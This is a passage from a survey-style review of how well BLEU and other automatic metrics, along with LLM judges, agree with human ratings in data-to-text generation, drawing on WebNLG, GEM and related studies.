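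Caglayan and colleagues compared the effects of different kinds of damage on automatic scores, using human-written image captions as the outputs. Replacing every "a" with a placeholder cut BLEU from 20.0 to 9.2. Replacing an equal number of randomly chosen content words did more harm to the meaning but cut BLEU only to 13.6. METEOR and BERTScore fell further when the content words were replaced, which is the more sensible order. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered BLEU by only a third of a point, because "woman" made up about one word in 200.

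### Raising BLEU on purpose

If BLEU measures quality, a system that learns to raise it should also write better texts. Hargreaves and colleagues tested this with beam search, the usual procedure, in which a neural generator keeps only a few of the most probable unfinished sentences at each step. They trained a second network to recognise candidates in the bottom quarter by BLEU, and used it to decide which unfinished sentences to drop. Because unfinished sentences are hard to judge, the program first completed each one with the most probable next words.

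BLEU rose from 64.78 to 66.71 on the restaurant descriptions and from 42.10 to 47.92 on WebNLG. With a beam of three sentences, the method's final candidates included an exact copy of a reference for 100 of 547 restaurant inputs, compared with 60 for ordinary beam search.

Two of the researchers then judged pairs of restaurant descriptions for fluency, 50 pairs each, without knowing which system had written each text. They found the two texts equally fluent in 76% of cases and preferred each system's text in 12%. A larger check for invented and repeated facts showed no significant difference between the systems, and for 95% of inputs neither system made such an error. The judges ignored omissions because the human-written references had so many.

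Hargreaves and colleagues suggest that BLEU may not be accurate enough even for comparing similar systems. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the human evaluation compared the new system with a stronger baseline than ordinary beam search. This baseline corrects the generator's bias towards short sentences, and its BLEU was 66.47, only 0.24 points below the new system's. With so small a difference, a tie in the human evaluation is roughly what we would expect even if BLEU were accurate. The gain of 5.8 points on WebNLG would have been a more informative test, but nobody collected human judgements for it.

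### Real and shuffled answers

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used a cruder kind of damage that needs no judgement about its severity. They had five language models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, and scored each answer against the replies people had posted. They then shuffled the answers so that each was paired with a different question, and scored them again. The shuffled scores show how much similarity arises between any two pieces of fluent English.

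The table gives average scores out of 100. The last column uses Cohen's d, which divides an average difference by its spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. BLEU-1 counts only single words, and cosine similarity compares one vector for each whole text.

| Score | Real answers, range over five models | Shuffled answers | Largest difference between two models (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 | below 0.14 |
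| ROUGE-L | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore precision | 84.8–86.7 | 83.5 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 | below 0.1 |

Every score in the table was higher for real answers than for shuffled ones. Cosine similarity separated the two most clearly, with a d of about 2, but its averages for the five models were almost the same. BLEU-1 also barely separated the models. BERTScore precision seemed to separate them well, but it ranked them almost exactly by answer length, from shortest to longest. After a statistical adjustment for length, its largest difference between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09.

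Krishnappa and colleagues describe this as a trade-off built into the scores, since all of them rated the same answers. They acknowledge that the five models may instead simply be about equally good. They had no independent ranking of the models and no human ratings. As judged by three other language models, the answers differed only slightly in how well they reflected the posted replies. Opinion questions also have far looser references than a set of triples, so the figures themselves don't apply to data-to-text generation.

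The logic does carry over. A score can pass every test against shuffled or damaged texts and still be unable to rank good systems correctly. Once the obvious errors are gone, the remaining differences will determine the ranking, and they may be as irrelevant as answer length was here.

### A language model in place of the raters

Hand-written templates produce only the errors their writers thought of. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) used language models to introduce the errors instead, hoping to replace human ratings altogether. A model rewrites each reference at six levels, from a faithful paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5). A good score should fall as the level rises, and Spearman's correlation measures how consistently it does.

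To check the method, they tested seven scores in four settings each, 28 variants in all, on datasets that already had human ratings. They computed each variant's correlation with the human ratings and with the damage levels, then measured how similarly the two sets of correlations ranked the variants, which they call the meta-correlation. A value near 1 means that a researcher would choose the same score using artificial damage as using human ratings.

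None of the tasks was data-to-text generation. On Czech and Slovak question answering, the meta-correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.96, depending on the model and the prompt. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 for summarisation and was never above 0.52 for translation from English into Czech or Icelandic. For translation from Czech into Ukrainian it reached 0.95, partly because the standard ROUGE program discards most Cyrillic letters, which put its variants near the bottom of both lists. A researcher with no human ratings could not tell whether a new task was more like Czech question answering or more like summarisation.

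A high meta-correlation doesn't show how good any one score is. On the Czech questions, BLEU with sequences of up to four words correlated at 0.34 with human ratings but between −0.30 and 0.03 with the damage levels, probably because BLEU often scores a near-copy with one wrong fact higher than a faithful paraphrase. BLEU came near the bottom of both lists, so the lists still agreed. The method can therefore help choose between scores, but it can't estimate how closely a score will follow human opinion. The damage levels are also only instructions to a model, which may not follow them consistently, especially in languages it handles less well.

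### Rewriting that adds no information

Developers often tune systems to a score, which can lead to systems that exploit its weaknesses. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, therefore propose two requirements besides correlation with human ratings. A score should fall when a text loses relevant information, for example when every other sentence is deleted. It should also not rise when someone rewrites the text without adding relevant information, whether by rephrasing it, appending uninformative sentences or making its claims sound more extreme.

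Information theory offers a way to meet the second requirement. Mutual information, I, measures how much one text reveals about another. If X is the output, Y the reference and σ any rewriting by someone who can't see the reference, then

I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

so no such rewriting can raise the score. In practice a program can only estimate I. If its average error is at most ε for both original and rewritten texts, rewriting can raise the expected score by up to 2ε. The best version that Xu and colleagues tested splits the reference into single statements and has a language model decide which of them the output supports. It does the same with a reference for an unrelated task and subtracts the result, so vague text that would fit anything earns nothing.

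Xu and colleagues ran their tests on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The new score did not rise significantly in any of the 30 rewriting tests, but it failed to fall in 3 of the 37 tests in which the text lost information. Four language models prompted to rate the texts directly had agreed best with human ratings, but rewriting raised their scores in 18 to 26 of the 30 tests. A variant of the new score that compares whole texts also passed all 30 rewriting tests but missed 15 of the 37 losses. A score that reacts to very little can easily pass the rewriting tests, and one that gave every text the same number would pass them all. Xu and colleagues did not run either set of tests on BLEU. They point out that a fixed list of manipulations will miss any new trick that a system learns while training against the score.

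For data-to-text generation, the second requirement suits semantic accuracy better than overall quality. Smoothing out a stiff, template-written sentence adds no facts, but readers would rightly rate the result as more fluent, so a score meant to cover fluency should rise.

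## Correlation studies in data-to-text generation

*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of evaluation practice, found that most papers either had no human evaluation or did not test whether its results correlated with the automatic scores. Most of the evidence on correlation therefore comes from a few studies designed to measure it, and their results depend heavily on which systems, texts and human criteria they used.

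### Clear wording and accurate content

Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), tested BLEU and four other scores on wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. A typical forecast reads "SSW 16-20 gradually backing SSE then falling variable 4-8 by late evening", with speeds in knots. They chose these forecasts because several generators already existed for the same data. SumTime, a program of hand-written rules, produced draft forecasts for a working weather service. A hybrid system used SumTime's rules for wording but took its content from human forecasts. Several versions of a statistical generator called pCRU also took their content from human forecasts, and one of them picked its rules at random. The study also included a simple template program and the human forecasts themselves.

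In the first experiment, all the texts for a given date expressed the same content. Nine experienced forecast readers and 21 other people gave each text a single mark from 0 to 5. Across five systems, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the average marks was 0.70 for the experienced readers and 0.80 for the others. NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives rare word sequences more weight, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.89, respectively.

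The second experiment assessed language and content separately. Fourteen new experts saw the wind data and rated seven kinds of text for clarity and for accuracy on seven-point scales. Three meteorologists wrote the reference texts from the same data.

| Texts compared | Score | Correlation with clarity | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven kinds | BLEU | 0.58 | −0.28 |
| All seven kinds | NIST | 0.70 | −0.12 |
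| Five kinds with the same content | BLEU | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Five kinds with the same content | NIST | 0.96 | 0.68 |

No automatic score correlated significantly with accuracy. The experts gave SumTime the highest average for both qualities, above the human forecasts, but its BLEU score ranked only fifth of the seven. The template program came second for accuracy and last on BLEU. These two programs selected which wind changes to report, while the others used the selections made in human forecasts. A system that makes a different but equally good selection matches less of the reference.

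Accuracy also mattered more to readers than readability. In an earlier comparison of forecasts, when readers found one text easier to read and the other more accurate, they preferred the more accurate text overall in 55% of these cases and the more readable one in 18%.

Reiter and Belz warn that each correlation rests on at most seven averages and that none would be significant under a strict statistical test. Wind forecasts use a tiny vocabulary and almost no grammar, so the findings may not apply to longer texts. They also note that a high clarity rating does not prove that a text helps people do their work. They recommend using BLEU-like scores cautiously, only to supplement human evaluation of language, and advise against using them to judge content.

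They also suggest why Stent and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2005, with scores that correlated with adequacy but not fluency. That study scored paraphrases against the original sentence as the only reference, so a system that changed little would score high and rarely distort the meaning, whether or not it wrote well.

### Single outputs

A system's average score doesn't show how its individual texts scored. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova and colleagues compared 21 scores with human ratings of 2,460 outputs. The outputs came from three trained generators for dialogue systems that recommend hotels and restaurants. Three crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. The researchers computed Spearman's correlation separately for each system and dataset, so differences between systems could not raise it.

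The best word-matching score correlated with informativeness at between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the system and dataset. For naturalness and quality, the best correlation never exceeded 0.20 in absolute value. Sentence length in words did as well as any other measure, and for one system it correlated with informativeness at 0.33, the highest positive correlation in the study. One generator wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference had "the donatello has internet". The median human rating for this output was 6 on all three criteria, while its word-matching scores, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4.

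The scores matched human ratings better on failures, such as an output that kept repeating "i but". Among outputs that people rated 1 or 2 for informativeness, the word-matching scores had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with the human ratings, while the highest correlation among the rest barely reached 0.2. But people gave such low ratings to no more than 7% of outputs, and rated 79% at 5 or 6 for informativeness. Current language models fail this obviously even less often, so their outputs are mostly the kind on which the scores did worst.

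Novikova and colleagues also concluded that automatic scores are reliable for whole systems. Their data support this only weakly, because they compared two systems on each of three datasets. The system with more word overlap had the higher average human rating for informativeness on all three datasets, for naturalness on two, and for quality on one, by 4.54 to 4.53. On one dataset, a system trained to raise BLEU and ROUGE had more word overlap than the other system but lower average ratings for naturalness and quality.

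### The record of BLEU across studies

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. He included a correlation only if it covered at least five systems or five texts. He took his thresholds from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of survival. Following criteria from a German institute that assesses treatments, he called a correlation high if it was at least 0.85, medium if it was between 0.70 and 0.85, and low if it was below 0.70.

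Correlations between automatic scores and human judgement were mostly medium or high for whole translation systems, but poor for single translations. In language generation, they were poor for both whole systems and single texts.

Even the translation results varied widely. Reiter listed ten years of results from one annual competition, all based on human rankings of news translations between German and English. From German into English, BLEU's correlation with the rankings was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. From English into German, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. A high correlation in one year was therefore a poor predictor of the next year's. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts, and all its correlations were low or negative.

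Reiter accepts BLEU for its original purpose, as a quick check while developing translation systems. He rejects it for evaluating other kinds of systems or single texts, and as a paper's main evidence that a new method works. His literature search ended in June 2017, so the review covers no large language models.

### How a few bad systems raise a correlation

Suppose five good systems have human ratings of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and BLEU scores of 53, 50, 52, 54 and 51 in the same order. Pearson's correlation between the two is 0. Adding a sixth system with a rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 20 raises the correlation to 0.99.

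Adding the bad system doesn't change the scores of the first five, but it lowers both averages, so the five good systems now score above average on both measures and the bad one far below. Pearson's correlation mostly reflects this one large gap, which gives no information about the order of the good systems. Spearman's correlation ignores the size of the gap but still rises from 0 to 0.43, because BLEU correctly ranks the bad system last.

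The wind forecasts show the same effect. In the second experiment, the pCRU version that picked its rules at random had an average clarity of 3.64, while the other four kinds of text with the same content averaged between 4.50 and 4.79. Recomputing the correlations from the published averages without that version lowers BLEU's correlation with clarity from 0.86 to about 0.3, and NIST's from 0.96 to about 0.5. Four kinds of text are too few for a firm estimate, but most of the high correlation came from the difference between the random version and the others.

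An outlier may also explain some disagreements between studies. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) reports Pearson correlations for BLEU of 0.86 with grammar, 0.81 with fluency and 0.78 with semantic accuracy across the nine WebNLG systems of 2017. Shimorina used rank correlations on the same ratings and found no significant correlation between BLEU and any of the three. Different statistical tests may also have contributed.

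To detect outliers, Mathur and colleagues use the median, which one extreme system can't shift far. If s is a system's human score, they compute

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

and remove any system whose z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. For translation from English into Kazakh, this lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. For Gujarati into English, it raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had overrated the outlier.

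However, a low correlation among good systems does not prove that a score fails. For German into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was −1 for the top four systems but 1 for those ranked second to fifth, although the two groups differ by only one system. When systems are nearly equal, their order in the human ratings may be due to chance, and then no score could predict it.

### Comparing a text with its triples

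All these scores need reference texts. Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, tested whether a program could instead compare a text directly with its input triples. They evaluated 29 methods on two sets of 100 texts. The older set contains outputs of ten systems from the 2017 WebNLG competition. They created the newer set themselves so that its texts could not have been in any method's training data. They generated these texts from triples about people and cities, using five systems that ranged from a hand-written grammar to fine-tuned language models. Three people rated each text from 1 to 3 for how correctly it represents the triples.

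The methods use three definitions of semantic consistency. The first counts a text as consistent if its wording resembles the input, as measured by BLEU, ROUGE and edit distance. The second compares vectors for the text and the input, which should be similar. BERTScore and SBERT, which represents a whole sentence as one vector, use this definition. The third relies on the score from a trained model such as BLEURT or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate the text. The researchers gave three language models the instructions written for human raters, and also combined the models' ratings.

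Every method was run twice, once with the triples in their original notation and once as plain text. The conversion only replaced vertical bars and underscores with spaces, so "San_Antonio" became "San Antonio". The table gives Pearson correlations with the mean human rating.

| Definition | Method | Older set, original | Older set, plain text | Newer set, original | Newer set, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
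| Similar wording | BLEU | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Similar wording | ROUGE-L | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Similar vectors | BERTScore | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Similar vectors | SBERT (cosine) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Model's rating | BLEURT | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Model's rating | Three LLM judges combined | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Methods based on wording did worst on both sets. But defining consistency as a model's rating did not guarantee a good result. InferSent, an older model that Huidrom and colleagues put in the same group as BLEURT, had a correlation near or below zero on the newer set. The quality of the model evidently matters as much as the definition. The order of the leading methods is uncertain, because with 100 texts a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.74.

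Plain text slightly raised the correlations of most automatic scores, by 0.07 on average on the older set and 0.04 on the newer one. But it cut the combined LLM judges' correlation on the older set from 0.64 to 0.37. Huidrom and colleagues suspect that the language models had seen the WebNLG data in training and could recognise which text belonged to which triples until the notation changed. The judges' correlation did not drop like this on the newer set, which fits the explanation, but they did not test it directly. If they are right, the newer set gives the more trustworthy estimate.

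The low figures for BLEU and ROUGE don't apply to their normal use with references. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) cites Shimorina's correlations for single texts on WebNLG ratings from the same competition, which were 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, both with references. METEOR's figure is higher than any of the 29 methods achieved on the older set, though the coefficients and samples differ. Dušek and Kasner's own method, which uses a language model to check whether the text follows from the triples and vice versa, reached 0.63 without references. A reference helps a word-matching score considerably because it restates the triples in ordinary prose.

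### Answers about charts

References helped much less in a recent test on more open-ended answers. *LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) studied agents that answer questions about a dataset with a chart and a written explanation. The 120 responses came from eight language models, including Claude Opus 4 and models of the GPT-5 family. Two trained specialists rated each response from 0 to 100 on several criteria. Spearman's correlation with these ratings was 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore.

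When one user asked for the top ten customers by profit in 2023, the model plotted sales instead and wrote "These are the most profitable customers in 2023." The same sentence would be a good explanation of a correct chart, so it could match a reference word for word and still be false. Detecting the error requires checking the chart against the data. Palani and Setlur developed 13 checks that need no reference, some of which repeat the calculation behind the chart. The checks' median correlation with the human ratings was 0.60.

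Eight of the 13 checks concern the chart, while BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore compare only the explanations. These metrics may therefore do worse partly because they leave out the chart, which is half of the response. References were also useful for comparing structure instead of wording. In *Lexara* (2026), the toolkit on which the new checks build, scores that compared a chart's data, fields and type with a reference correlated with human ratings at 0.68 to 0.79.

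Even checks against structural references can reject good answers. Palani and Setlur examined 36 responses for which checks with and without references gave clearly conflicting results. They classified 44% as valid alternatives to the reference, 32% as differences in the wording of the explanation's assumptions, and only 24% as real errors.

### BLEU as a signal during development

Defenders of BLEU can accept most of these results and still argue that developers only need a quick way to tell whether a change to a system helped, not a measure that is fair to every design. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) takes this position on translation, describing BLEU as adequate for comparing two similar systems but not two very different ones. This is plausible because two versions of one system usually phrase things similarly. If BLEU penalises that phrasing unfairly,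 the penalty affects both versions and largely cancels out.

The wind forecasts give this argument some support. BLEU scores were far too low for SumTime, which worked differently from the other systems. But BLEU ranked the three versions of pCRU in the second experiment in the same order as the experts' ratings for both clarity and accuracy, and only one adjacent pair was swapped among the four versions in the first experiment. However, versions of one system are often close in quality as well as design, and small differences are harder to detect. One of the pCRU versions chose its rules at random, which made these versions easier to rank than most of those compared during development.

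Dhingra and colleagues ran a harder test with WikiBio, a dataset of biographical tables and short descriptions. They compared four very different systems, then 13 settings of the best one, a neural network. The settings varied in how the network searched for its output, how strongly it favoured longer texts, and whether another model chose among candidates. Crowdworkers made 8,800 choices between pairs of texts, from which the researchers calculated a human score for each system and setting. The table gives the Pearson correlations between automatic scores and these human scores.

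| Score | Four different systems | 13 settings of one system |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| METEOR | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| PARENT | 0.91 | 0.76 |

If the defence were right, BLEU should do better in the right-hand column, but it did worse. It was still the best of the scores that use only references. Tuning the network with ROUGE would probably have produced a worse setting. For individual pairs of texts, BLEU matched the human choice 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

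WikiBio is a difficult dataset for BLEU because 62% of its references contain facts that are missing from the table. Many of the other references leave out much of the table, so BLEU penalises outputs that include more of it, even when people like them. WebNLG's references follow their triples more closely. On that dataset, Jagfeld and colleagues' manual check supported a BLEU gap of more than ten points between two copies of one network. However, that gap was far larger than the differences developers usually have to judge, and none of these studies repeated the test of 13 settings on WebNLG.

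BLEU can also miss real improvements. Mathur and colleagues looked at pairs of translation systems whose BLEU scores did not differ significantly, and found that people judged one system better in half of them. A developer who kept only the changes that raised BLEU would have discarded many good ones. Gains of three to five points were more reliable, but people still saw no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs with gains of that size. Reiter and Belz accepted automatic scores as feedback between human evaluations, but advised against letting a program use them to tune a system's settings.

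## System rankings after large language models entered the comparison

Most of the correlation studies compared systems that researchers had built or trained for a single dataset. A generator trained on WebNLG learns to write like the people who wrote the dataset's texts, so its outputs tend to match the test references in wording as well as content. A general-purpose language model given only a prompt generates its texts without this training. If they are as good as a trained system's but less similar to the references, a score based on matching will rank the model too low.

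### GPT-3.5 and the best system of 2020

The best English systems already matched human writers before large language models entered the comparison. Amazon's entry had the highest BLEU score in the 2020 WebNLG competition, and raters placed its texts level with the human-written references, so BLEU was roughly consistent with the raters' judgement of which system was best.

In *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) ran four language models on the same test set without training them for it. They used one prompt that only stated the task (zero-shot) and another that added worked examples (few-shot). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did best. Four annotators, all colleagues or collaborators of the researchers, then judged 100 texts from each source, rating fluency from 1 to 5 and answering yes or no to whether a text added nothing to the data and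 left nothing out.

| Texts | BLEU | Fluency | Nothing added | Nothing omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 52.7 | 4.50 | 88% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 49.7 | 4.33 | 91% | 93% |
| Amazon's 2020 entry | 54.0 | 4.33 | 90% | 82% |
| Human references | – | 4.28 | 83% | 92% |

The only significant differences in the table concern omissions, where both versions of GPT-3.5 did better than Amazon's system. BLEU ranks Amazon's system above both. Its lead of 1.3 points over few-shot GPT-3.5 is too small to mean much, and chrF++ scored the two equally. Its lead of 4.3 points over the zero-shot version is a bigger problem for BLEU. Many papers would report a gain of that size as a clear improvement, yet zero-shot GPT-3.5 left out fewer facts and was not significantly worse on anything else.

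### BLEU in Irish, Welsh and Maltese

The 2023 WebNLG competition moved to languages with little training data. For their entry, Lorandi and Belz used a few-shot prompt to generate English text with GPT-3.5, then translated it with Google Translate. *The 2023 WebNLG Shared Task on Low Resource Languages* (Cripwell, Belz and colleagues, 2023) reports that professional translators' ratings of these texts did not differ significantly from their ratings of the human references on any criterion in Irish, Welsh or Maltese. Yet the BLEU scores were only 20.4 in Irish, 21.3 in Maltese and 25.1 in Welsh, each less than half the English score.

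Lorandi and Belz give two possible reasons. BLEU needs whole words to match, and GPT-3.5 had probably seen the English WebNLG texts in training but not the new translations. They conclude that "BLEU simply does not work" when outputs and references do not come from the same narrow range of texts.

A third possible reason for the drop is the number of references. The English test set has 2.89 per input on average, but the translators produced only one per input in Irish, Welsh and Maltese. Using a single reference lowers BLEU however good the text is. Russian, which had 2.52 references on average, offers a rough comparison. An Indian team's system, which generated English and then translated it, scored 36.0 in Russian but between 15.7 and 21.0 in the other three languages. Translation into Russian may also be better, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the references. Rescoring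 the English outputs against one reference each would help isolate it, but Lorandi and Belz report no such test.

They also stress that other scores did not collapse in the same way, but those scores did get worse. For few-shot GPT-3.5, chrF++ fell from 0.69 in English to between 0.51 and 0.55. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, so that higher is worse, rose from 0.42 to between 0.64 and 0.69. BLEU exaggerates such changes because it is calculated from matching runs of up to four words. If each word has an independent 80% chance of matching, 41% of four-word runs match and BLEU is about 57. If the chance drops to 60%, those figures fall to 13% and about 28.

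None of this affects the order of systems within a language, because they all faced the same references.

| Language | System | BLEU | Fluency | Nothing added | Nothing omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | GPT-3.5 and Google Translate | 20.4 | 3.83 | 83% | 85% |
| Irish | Hand-written rules | 16.7 | 3.35 | 84% | 81% |
| Irish | Fine-tuned multilingual T5 | 15.9 | 2.98 | 55% | 51% |
| Irish | Fine-tuned T5 and translation | 15.7 | 3.39 | 65% | 58% |
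| Maltese | GPT-3.5 and Google Translate | 21.3 | 4.06 | 91% | 86% |
| Maltese | Fine-tuned T5 and translation | 16.5 | 3.74 | 69% | 56% |
| Maltese | Fine-tuned multilingual T5 | 14.0 | 3.34 | 52% | 46% |
| Welsh | GPT-3.5 and Google Translate | 25.1 | 3.25 | 86% | 77% |
| Welsh | Fine-tuned T5 and translation | 21.0 | 2.67 | 60% | 47% |
| Welsh | Fine-tuned multilingual T5 | 17.0 | 2.35 | 45% | 33% |

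In Maltese and Welsh, BLEU ranked the three systems in the same order as people did on all three criteria. In Irish, it correctly placed GPT-3.5 first overall but was less reliable for the other systems. The rule-based program scored only 0.8 points higher than the multilingual T5 model, although people found no additions in 84% of the rule-based program's texts, compared with 55% of T5's. GPT-3.5 scored 3.7 points higher than the rule-based program, but the two did not differ significantly in accuracy. BLEU therefore ranked the systems mostly correctly, though its absolute scores were uninformative and the gaps between them were misleading.

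The systems differed so much in quality that they were fairly easy to rank. The training data may also have made BLEU more reliable here. GPT-3.5's rivals in these languages had trained on machine translations rather than human-written texts, whereas Amazon's English system had learned from texts much like the test references. This could explain why BLEU placed GPT-3.5 correctly in Welsh but not in English, though a single English comparison is weak evidence.

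For single texts, BLEU's correlations with the ratings of fluency, additions and omissions were only 0.14 to 0.33 across the three languages, whereas Shimorina had found 0.49 to 0.73 on the 2017 WebNLG outputs. Cripwell and colleagues attribute the low correlations to systems that no longer learn from the reference texts. The ratings must account for some of the weakness, because only one person judged each text and two of the three criteria were yes-or-no judgements. Annotators also agreed poorly about fluency in training, with an average kappa of about 0.25. In Russian, BLEU's correlations never exceeded 0.10, but the organisers considered those ratings unreliable. Three annotators dropped out after the training session, three-quarters of the others failed its quality check, and the ratings showed only one significant difference between systems.

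### The GEM evaluation of 2024

A larger human evaluation came from GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics), a research initiative that runs shared tasks. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, report the results for seven English systems:

- a GPT-4 pipeline, in which a fine-tuned model prepares the input for GPT-4;
- Mixtral, an open model, with retrieved material in its prompt;
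- a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters;
- a pipeline of rules and two Mistral models;
- a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters;
- a program that uses only hand-written rules;
- a second rule-based program, with a small language model that paraphrases its output.

Each input had between two and seven triples. Half of the inputs came from the WebNLG test set and half from Wikidata, a different database, to test how systems handled unfamiliar relations. Both halves had three versions. The factual version might state that Barack Obama was born in 1961. The counterfactual version swaps in another entity of the same kind, so that Lady Gaga was born in 1961. The fictional version has an invented person, Wonyer Lator, born in 4397. In the last two versions, a language model that relies on what it remembers about the world will contradict the data.

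Each of the six sets had 180 inputs. Annotators from Amazon's crowdworking site, Mechanical Turk, had to pass a training task before rating each text from 1 to 7 for the absence of omissions, the absence of additions, grammaticality and fluency. At least two people rated every text, which produced 62,756 ratings in English. Annotators agreed more about omissions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64) and additions (0.67) than about grammaticality (0.47) and fluency (0.43).

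Annotators of the Spanish outputs, which came from three systems, agreed more closely, with alphas between 0.72 and 0.85. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the annotators' bilingual skills may have made them better raters. They also suggest that some may have used language models to do the work, which high agreement doesn't rule out.

The next table gives the English averages for the factual WebNLG inputs, the only set for which annotators also rated human-written texts. Averages in the same column that share a letter do not differ significantly.

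| Texts | No omissions | No additions | Grammaticality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 pipeline | 5.42 CD | 5.82 A | 6.39 A | 6.29 A |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 5.49 BC | 5.56 AB | 6.11 B | 6.04 B |
| Mixtral with retrieval | 5.79 A | 5.61 AB | 6.07 B | 5.98 B |
| Mistral pipeline | 5.45 C | 5.59 AB | 6.01 B | 5.89 B |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 4.99 E | 4.85 C | 5.59 C | 5.61 C |
| Rules and paraphraser | 4.88 E | 4.85 C | 5.51 C | 5.50 C |
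| Human-written | 5.14 DE | 5.05 C | 5.43 C | 5.41 C |
| Rules only | 5.74 AB | 5.41 B | 4.53 D | 4.69 D |

In the WebNLG competitions of 2017, 2020 and 2023, human-written texts were always in the first or second group, but here they were in the third or fourth. Their average fluency score was 5.41, compared with 6.29 for the GPT-4 pipeline.

The reference texts' lower marks for language are not very surprising. The original WebNLG writers had to express a given set of triples and nothing else, which leads to stiff prose, while language models now write very smoothly. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that raters judge texts relative to the best ones they see. The reference texts date from 2020, so if that is right, their fall from the top group would partly reflect better competition.

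The human-written texts' low marks for accuracy are harder to explain. Awkward wording may make people rate the content more harshly. This explanation has some support, because people's ratings of content and language were closely related, and four language models acting as judges put the human-written texts in the top group for omissions. But people rated the rule-based program's content above the human writers', even though its prose was clumsier still. The program copies names directly from the data, which may make its texts easier to check. The human texts also have real faults. Lorandi and Belz's annotators found added content in 17% of the English references they judged and missing content in 8%.

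### References that are worse than the outputs

A reference-based score takes the reference as its ideal, so it can't reward an output for improving on it. Take an input that gives Trane's founding place, its location and its number of employees, with this reference:

"Trane was founded in La Crosse and is located in Ireland."

The reference omits the number of employees. An output that repeats it exactly has a BLEU of 100. A second output adds "It has 29,000 employees." and is complete. Of its 17 tokens, 12 match the reference, as do 11 of its 16 two-token sequences, 10 of its 15 three-token sequences and 9 of its 14 four-token sequences. Its BLEU is 68, so a developer who trusted the score would choose the output that omits the number of employees.

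The same thing happens with fluency. A system whose prose is less fluent than the references can improve by matching them more closely. Once its prose is better than theirs, further improvement often means writing differently, which loses matches and lowers the score. Extra references help only if at least some are as well written as the output.

A ranking can still be correct if the better systems share more wording with a mediocre reference than the worse ones do. But nobody can tell from the scores alone whether they do, and the references in a test set stay the same while systems improve.

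In the GEM data, almost every system had unexpectedly high BLEU, METEOR, chrF++ and BERTScore results on the counterfactual Wikidata inputs, but people rated nearly all the systems lower on these inputs than on the factual ones. The fine-tuned Llama 2 model, for example, fell from 5.55 to 5.02 for fluency and from 4.97 to 4.37 for the absence of additions. Sedoc and colleagues suspect a problem with the quality of the references in one or both sets, but have not found the cause. They also suggest that people may find counterfactual texts hard to write and to judge. Writers who describe facts they know to be false might, for instance, stay closer to the wording of the triples, which would make their texts easier for any system to match.

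### Automatic scores and LLM judges over six systems

Sedoc and colleagues computed system-level correlations for the six systems that covered all the English inputs, a group that excludes the GPT-4 pipeline. They compared people's rankings with those from BLEU, METEOR, chrF++ and BERTScore, and with the average ratings of four LLM judges (o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of DeepSeek-R1). Each judge received the same information as the human annotators, and the paid services cost less than 60 dollars in total.

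The Spearman correlation between the judges' system rankings and the human rankings was 0.94 for omissions, additions and fluency, and 0.89 for grammaticality. With six systems, 0.94 means that the two rankings differed only by swapping two adjacent systems. For omissions, these were the rules-only program and the Mistral pipeline, whose average human scores differed by just 0.01. For individual texts, the correlations between the judges' scores and human scores were mostly between 0.4 and 0.5.

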